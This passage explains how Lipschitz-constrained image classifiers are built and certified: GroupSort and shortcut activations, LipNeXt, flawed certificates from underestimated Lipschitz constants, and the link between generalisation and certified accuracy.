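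As Brau and colleagues recount, Anil, Lucas and Grosse showed in 2019 that norm-limited layers with ReLUs cannot represent the absolute value without weakening the gradient, however many are stacked. To fix this, they proposed GroupSort, an activation function that sorts the values within small groups of units instead of setting negative values to zero. Sorting only reorders the values, so it preserves the vector's length.

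For example, a two-layer network that sorts its hidden values can compute |x| with weight matrices of norm 1. The first layer turns x into the pair x/√2 and −x/√2. Sorting puts the larger value first, giving |x|/√2 and −|x|/√2. The last layer subtracts the second from the first and divides by √2, which gives |x|. Anil and colleagues proved that GroupSort networks with suitably limited weights can approximate any Lipschitz function with a single output. Their proof is for the ℓ∞ norm, and Brau and colleagues caution that it does not automatically carry over to ℓ2.

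ReLU can also work if the layer has a shortcut. For example, a layer that computes x − 2·max(x, 0) outputs −|x| and has Lipschitz constant 1. In 2025, Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb proved that networks built from such shortcut layers can approximate every single-output function with Lipschitz constant 1.

LipNeXt takes the absolute value of three quarters of its channels and leaves the rest unchanged. Neither this function nor GroupSort caps its output. A cap would reduce the margin without lowering the Lipschitz constant below 1.

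### Faulty certificates

A certificate can be wrong if the computed value of L is too small. Power iteration approaches the operator norm from below, so stopping early underestimates L and makes the certified radius too large. If the true constant is 1 and the estimate is 0.9, every radius is 11% too large. Gram iteration approaches the norm from above, so its certificates remain valid even if it is stopped early.

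Tobler, Syeda and Murray found flaws of this general kind in GloRo's reference code while building a certifier with a machine-checked proof. Brau and colleagues report that, in one demonstration, 98.42% of the MNIST test images had certificates at a radius of 1.58, but attacks found more adversarial examples within that distance than would be possible if the certificates were valid. They raise a related concern about LipNeXt. Its low-precision arithmetic reduces the computation needed for training, but the matrices are then only approximately orthogonal, and the validity of the Lipschitz constant depends on every rounding step.

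### Where generalisation comes in

Limiting the operator norms also tightens generalisation bounds, because the spectral bound contains the product of these norms. In Farnia and colleagues' AlexNet experiments, spectral normalisation tightened the margin bounds about 100-fold after ordinary training and 100,000-fold after training against either of the fixed-budget attacks. It also made random labels much harder to fit, while keeping or improving accuracy on the true ones. For smooth activation functions, Farnia and colleagues proved bounds on test error under each attack. The part of each bound due to the attack vanishes as the norms become small.

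The certificate does not depend on these bounds. It applies to one trained network at one input, and its proof uses only L and m, not the number of training images or the class of functions the network could have computed. A network with L = 1 that has memorised random labels therefore has valid certificates for its wrong answers.

Generalisation also matters, because it affects how many new images are classified correctly with a wide margin. When Hu and colleagues enlarged LipNeXt without adding data, its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 kept rising but its certified accuracy fell. This robust overfitting occurred even though the network's Lipschitz constant was at most 1 at every size. Adding generated images to the training data eliminated this overfitting and raised certified accuracy at radius 108/255 from 43.3% to 54.9%, with the network's size unchanged at 256 million parameters.
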